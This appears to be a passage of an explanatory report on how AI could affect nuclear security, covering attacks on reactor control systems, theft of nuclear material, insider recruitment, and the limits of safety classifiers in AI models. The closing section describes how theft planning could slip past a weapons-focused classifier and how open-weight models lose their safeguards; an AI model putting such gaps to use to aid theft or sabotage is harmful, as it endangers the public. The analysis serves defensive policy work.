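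Operators can reasonably argue that an air gap still limits an AI-assisted attacker, who can't see what the malware finds after crossing it or correct the malware's mistakes. A frontier model also needs far more computing power than an industrial controller has, so the attacker can't simply send the model in with the malware. AI could still help beforehand, for instance by studying stolen documents and testing the code against a simulated copy of the plant. That would make the malware less likely to fail without guidance, but someone would still have to get it across the air gap.

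### New equipment and small reactors

Benjamin and Hoff are more worried about where plant technology is heading, because control systems in different industries increasingly use the same standard components. This helps both engineers and attackers, who have to learn only one type of system. Knowledge gained from attacking a water company could be used against a nuclear plant with few changes.

Keeping old systems is also risky, because they become expensive to maintain and the people who understand them retire. American owners must at least evaluate the security effects of a modification before they make it. *Outpacing Cyber Threats* (2016), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), went further and urged operators to reduce the complexity of their digital systems and consider simpler or non-digital equipment for the most critical functions. This advice still applies to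 AI-assisted attacks, because an AI system can't hack a relay that runs no software.

Small reactors pose a harder problem because some developers want to run them with few staff or from a distant control room. A data diode would block the remote operator's commands, so remotely operated reactors would lack the protection that makes large plants so hard to attack from outside.

But a small reactor also has much less heat to remove. One day after shutdown, a microreactor that had been producing 20 megawatts of heat would give off roughly 80 kilowatts, compared with 12 megawatts for the large reactor described earlier. Many designs remove this heat without pumps, by natural circulation or through the reactor's walls. If that cooling needs no computer, an attacker who takes over the controls can cause an outage but not a meltdown. Regulators would have to establish this for each design before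 allowing weaker isolation, and the consequence-based rule gives them a way to do so.

### Flaws found faster than plants can fix them

An AI model may be able to turn a newly published security flaw into a working attack within hours, but a nuclear plant can take months to install the fix. Engineers first have to show that the change won't disturb anything else, and some equipment is accessible only during refueling, typically every 18 to 24 months.

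A flaw that no attacker can reach does little harm, so a plant can tolerate slow patching as long as the isolation holds. But slow patching makes the plant depend more heavily on that one barrier. If an infected laptop gets past it, the attacker may find many old flaws to exploit. NTI proposed what it called active defense, in which staff look for intruders and are ready to remove them, instead of trusting the perimeter.

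That takes trained people, and Benjamin and Hoff expect British nuclear companies to run short of them by 2027. Using contractors would fill some of the gap but give more outsiders access to sensitive systems.

### When owners don't follow the rules

Nuclear operators can fall far short of the cybersecurity rules. In October 2024 a London court fined Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear waste site, £332,500 for cybersecurity failures between 2019 and 2023. The company had pleaded guilty to charges that included missing required annual checks of its operational technology. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the case, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

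The regulator caught and punished the failures, but only after they had lasted about four years. A diode shown in the design gives no protection if someone has run a cable around it, and annual checks are how a company finds such a bypass. AI makes such neglect more dangerous because an automated attacker can try every forgotten connection with little effort.

### A worked example with invented numbers

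A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which of these worries matters most. Suppose an attacker has to defeat four barriers: the office network (with a 0.1 chance of success), the checks on whatever crosses into the plant (0.1), the reactor protection system (0.05), and the backup cooling and its operators (0.01). If the barriers are independent, the chance of defeating all four is the product of these numbers, or 5 in a million.

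If AI raises the first two chances to 0.5, the overall risk becomes 25 times higher, at 125 in a million, which is still small. But suppose the last two barriers also share a component, so that one attack has a 0.01 chance of disabling both. The calculation then uses 0.01 in place of 0.05 × 0.01.

| Case | Chance per attempt | Multiple of original | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
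|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent barriers | 0.0005% | 1 | 0.05% |
| AI weakens the first two | 0.0125% | 25 | 1.2% |
| Last two can fail together | 0.01% | 20 | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.25% | 500 | 22% |

The shared component raises the risk almost as much as AI does, and would do so even without AI. Because the two effects multiply, removing the shared component cuts the worst case by a factor of 20, and the owner doesn't have to stay ahead of any AI model to do it. This is a strong argument for keeping backup systems different from each other.

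The last column is the least realistic. It assumes that each attempt is independent, whereas real attempts would repeat the same mistakes and alert the defenders. It also assumes an attacker who wants to cause a release and keeps trying. In early 2025, Benjamin and Hoff thought it highly unlikely that any state intended a highly destructive attack on Britain's civil nuclear sector, but they considered temporary, limited disruption a realistic possibility.

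### What AI offers the defenders

Nuclear plants can monitor their isolated control networks more easily than most companies can monitor their office networks, because control traffic is much the same every day while office staff use their network unpredictably. Benjamin and Hoff note that monitoring software can easily learn what is normal on an isolated control network and will raise few false alarms.

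An isolated network can't normally use cloud-based security tools, but a data diode, which lets data flow only outward, makes some outside monitoring possible. The plant can send a copy of its network traffic to an AI system that watches for anything unusual and alerts staff. Because nothing can come back through the diode, the AI can't stop an attack itself, but an attacker who takes over the AI also can't use that connection to get into the plant's network.

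Software can also check whether the reactor's readings make sense. In a replay attack, the intruder feeds operators old, normal-looking measurements to hide what is happening. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis at Purdue University tested a detector for such attacks on real data from PUR-1, the university's small research reactor. They trained an AI model on the reactor's normal signals, then replaced up to six signals at once with replayed ones. The system identified which signals were false, and for how long, with at least 95 percent accuracy.

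That result is promising because an attacker who wants to melt a core has to keep the operators from noticing for as long as possible. But PUR-1 is tiny compared with a power reactor and has far fewer signals to watch. In a control room that runs around the clock, even occasional false alarms could also make operators lose patience with the detector.

AI inside a plant also needs protection, because an attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from or slip malicious code into an update. The IAEA has a research project on securing AI in nuclear facilities. In 2025 Benjamin and Hoff knew of no successful attack of this kind on operating equipment, and they thought the nuclear industry was unlikely to adopt AI features widely before 2030. They were more concerned about staff, because people who hand routine tasks to machines gradually lose the skill to do them. Staff need such skills to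 restore cooling by hand, which is one of the last barriers between a cyberattack and a release of radioactive material.

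## Could AI help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a site from inside?

Without attacking a reactor's cooling systems, a thief could steal nuclear material, but would need a few kilograms of the right kind and a way to get it past the guards, the locks and the site's records.

### Which material matters

Experts generally regard access to material as the main obstacle for a terrorist group that wants to build a crude nuclear bomb, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025). The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, an international treaty, sorts such material into three categories, partly by weight, and Category I gets the strictest protection. For enriched uranium, only the weight of the uranium-235 counts.

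| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or above | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so no quantity of it counts as Category I. A fresh fuel assembly for a large reactor holds roughly 500 kg of uranium. At 4.5 percent, that includes about 22 kg of uranium-235, over four times the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium. But the rest is uranium-238, and the mixture can't produce a nuclear explosion. A thief would need an enrichment plant to separate the two. Used fuel contains plutonium, but the fuel is too radioactive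 to handle safely without heavy shielding, and extracting the plutonium takes a chemical plant.

Most power plants therefore have nothing a bomb-maker could use directly. The main exceptions are plants that receive fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. Category I material is more common at research reactors that still run on highly enriched uranium, at factories that make fuel for those reactors or for naval reactors, and at plants that separate or store plutonium. Sellafield stores most of Britain's roughly 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, and a London court fined its operator for cybersecurity failures.

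The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the world's stocks at hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries, but this includes weapons programs. Some civilian stocks are shrinking. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries have pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and that two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have got rid of all of theirs. Removing the material prevents its theft however good a thief's AI is, so the hackers who targeted the operator of Poland's MARIA reactor in March 2026 couldn't have helped anyone steal highly enriched uranium from it.

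Some new reactors may raise the risk of theft. Their fuel, known as HALEU, contains between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235, which keeps it just below Category I. NTI wants the IAEA to study how attractive HALEU would be to a thief and to say how sites should protect it.

### The computers that guard it

Several computer systems help protect nuclear material. Access control opens doors for people with the right badge. Alarm systems collect signals from fences, doors and vaults, and cameras let guards see what set off an alarm. Material accounts record how much nuclear material a site has and where it is.

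In its main 2011 recommendations on physical protection, the IAEA tells states to protect these computers against "cyber attack, manipulation or falsification", as quoted in its *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities*. The IAEA is now revising the recommendations. NTI argues that the 2011 wording is too narrow because it leaves out many business systems. That seems right, since a personnel file can show who has access to a vault.

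Suppose a nuclear material store's accounts show that it started the year with 500 kg, received 40 kg and shipped 38 kg. It should then contain 502 kg, so if a count finds only 497 kg, 5 kg is missing. An intruder who falsified the accounts could hide that gap, but the seals, the weighing records and the other companies' shipping documents would still not match the false figure. This cross-check works only if the same intruder can't change all of those records.

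A cyberattack can't remove nuclear material by itself, so it would most likely help thieves on site by delaying the guards or keeping the owner from noticing the loss. Blanking a camera could backfire by alerting the guards, so they should worry more about cameras that show false footage.

### What the experts expected in 2025

In July and October 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organization, held two virtual workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts, along with separate consultations. Its partner, the Frontier Model Forum, represents developers of frontier AI models and paid for the workshops. The workshops focused on theft of Category I material and on sabotage serious enough to harm people outside a site.

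Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's account, divide an attack into three phases:

1. choosing a target
2. planning the attack and acquiring the skills for it
3. carrying it out

Participants generally expected AI to help most with the first two, which mostly involve gathering and analyzing information. They thought AI would make known kinds of attack faster and better targeted, and were less inclined to expect new kinds. AI might also help during the attack itself, for instance by falsifying data to mislead staff, but at the highest-risk sites someone would probably still have to get inside.

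Some participants doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can already sift through large amounts of data. This objection is fairly strong for finding documents but weaker for understanding them. A search engine can find every mention of a pump in a long safety report, but it can't explain how the plant's systems depend on each other.

All of this is expert opinion, and neither organization published a test to support it. The workshops took place before AI models completed whole simulated intrusions in 2026, so participants may have underestimated how much AI could do in the third phase.

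The Frontier Model Forum's funding matters most when considering who should act. Lackner and Kara conclude that the burden will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) adds that testing the security of nuclear sites may be a better focus than testing AI models. Both conclusions are convenient for AI companies, but they are probably correct, because a thief's main obstacle is the site, and a stronger vault works against attackers whichever AI model they use, or if they use none.

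NTI's November 2025 study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues), is less relevant here than its title suggests, because it is mostly about nuclear weapons forces. It deliberately excludes the help AI might give weak actors who want a bomb. The study is based on interviews with 32 experts and reports the range of their views, without seeking a consensus. Its section on proliferation and terrorism deals with secret uranium enrichment. Several interviewees feared that AI and advanced manufacturing could make a small, hidden enrichment plant easier to build, but they also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons program. A group that could enrich its own uranium wouldn't need to steal any, so better protection against theft at civilian sites wouldn't reduce this danger.

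Agreement among these publications is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few people know both fields. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) warned in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, that AI could expose nuclear staff and facilities to combined cyber, physical and information attacks. Their source was NTI's paper on the IAEA recommendations, which draws on Lackner's work. Shaw co-wrote both the Bulletin article and NTI's 2025 study.

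### Piecing together public documents

Some of the site-specific knowledge that AI models lack is already public. License applications, environmental reports and court filings describe buildings and equipment, and satellite images show a site's layout. Officials withhold the most sensitive parts, so a single document usually reveals little. Workshop participants worried that a frontier model could combine many documents, guess what was redacted, and fill the remaining gaps from documents about other sites with the same design.

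The volume of documents used to offer some protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people often had to request documents and then read them by hand. At two minutes a page, 50,000 pages would take one person about ten months of full-time work. An AI model can read them far faster, and in Finnish or Korean as easily as in English.

The AI's conclusions might still be wrong. A convincing guess about a redacted passage can be false, and drawings from a 20-year-old application may not match the building. Outsiders have few safe ways to check, and an armed group that relies on the wrong layout is likely to get caught. Someone who works at the site could check easily, which is one reason aggregation is more dangerous when an insider is involved.

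Should nuclear companies and regulators publish less? Lackner and Kara think states may need to discuss how to balance transparency and security. But secrecy also protects negligent owners from criticism. Outsiders could criticize the NRC's plans to relax its security rules only because the agency had published those plans. Withdrawing old documents would achieve little, since other people have copies and AI developers may already have trained models on them.

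A better policy would be to keep inspection results, fines and safety arguments public while withholding exact layouts and security arrangements. Before publishing anything new, an owner could give an AI model all the site's public documents and see what it can work out. That would test the experts' worry directly and cost very little.

### Deceiving or recruiting staff

Nearly every nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved an insider, according to NTI. Insiders can enter areas closed to outsiders, their colleagues trust them, and they can take months to prepare.

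In August 2014, somebody at Belgium's Doel-4 reactor drained the oil that lubricated the steam turbine. The damage kept the reactor shut for more than four months but released no radiation. Investigators never identified the saboteur, but they learned that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work.

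The sabotage at Doel-4 did not require AI. AI could be more useful to an insider who has access but doesn't understand the equipment. It could also help outsiders find and approach such an insider.

Shaw and colleagues describe how attackers could use phone data, social media and leaked records to identify people with nuclear responsibilities and send them individually tailored messages. They were writing about weapons staff, but the same kinds of data exist for civilian staff. They also cite research in which a computer model given 500 social media actions could predict people better than their spouses could. That study measured judgments of personality, though, and being anxious or impulsive is weak evidence that someone would help steal plutonium.

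AI also makes impersonation easier. Drawing on an earlier Vienna Center workshop with 23 experts, Lackner and Zarka (2025) warn in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* that AI could improve counterfeit certificates and help attackers trick staff. A convincing email that appears to come from a supplier might get an intruder a site visit or a floor plan without any employee knowingly helping.

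But each approach to an employee risks exposing the plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten employees would report a suspicious contact. A recruiter who approaches ten employees has a 65 percent chance of being reported at least once, and one who approaches 50 is almost certain to be reported. If three in ten would report it, the chance for ten approaches rises to 97 percent. Sending thousands of messages is therefore a poor use of AI for a recruiter, and a site benefits greatly from staff who report suspicious contacts.

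Staff won't speak up if they expect to be punished for it. NTI describes a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, a US government weapons facility, who in 2017 reported sexual assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. Managers at a workplace like that are unlikely to hear about a strange message from a recruiter. NTI wants the IAEA to recommend formal insider-threat programs and regular checks of security culture, in addition to the measures that sites take against outsiders. The two-person rule also remains useful, because a recruiter who has won over one employee still has to win over or get past the other.

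### Safeguards inside AI models

AI companies can try to stop their models from helping. The best-documented attempt in the nuclear field comes from Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and works against their spread. NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, based on warning signs the NNSA supplied.

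For privacy reasons, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead of data from the companies' real users. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. Only about 80 prompts were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second system corrected the mistakes by reviewing flagged conversations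 together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. At the time, Anthropic applied it to only part of Claude's traffic.

For theft and sabotage, the larger problem is that the classifier looks for weapons development, which it separates from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Somebody planning a theft might never mention a bomb. They might ask for a summary of an environmental report or a friendly message to an engineer, as thousands of people do for ordinary reasons. Filters against hacking or fraud could catch some of these requests, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it's hard to identify nuclear-security knowledge that is harmful by itself. AI companies also can't see the classified information they would need to judge which details matter.

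Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) drew up the nonbinding *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* after a conference of more than 100 experts. The principles call on developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and the seventh calls for resilience against AI-enhanced attacks meant to enable theft or sabotage.

Open-weight models limit all these measures, because users can remove the built-in safeguards and run the models on their own computers, where a company's classifier can't check the conversations. The Forum lists filtering sensitive nuclear documents out of the training data as an option, but notes that researchers don't yet know how well this works. Filtering would do little against aggregation, because the attacker can give the model the documents.
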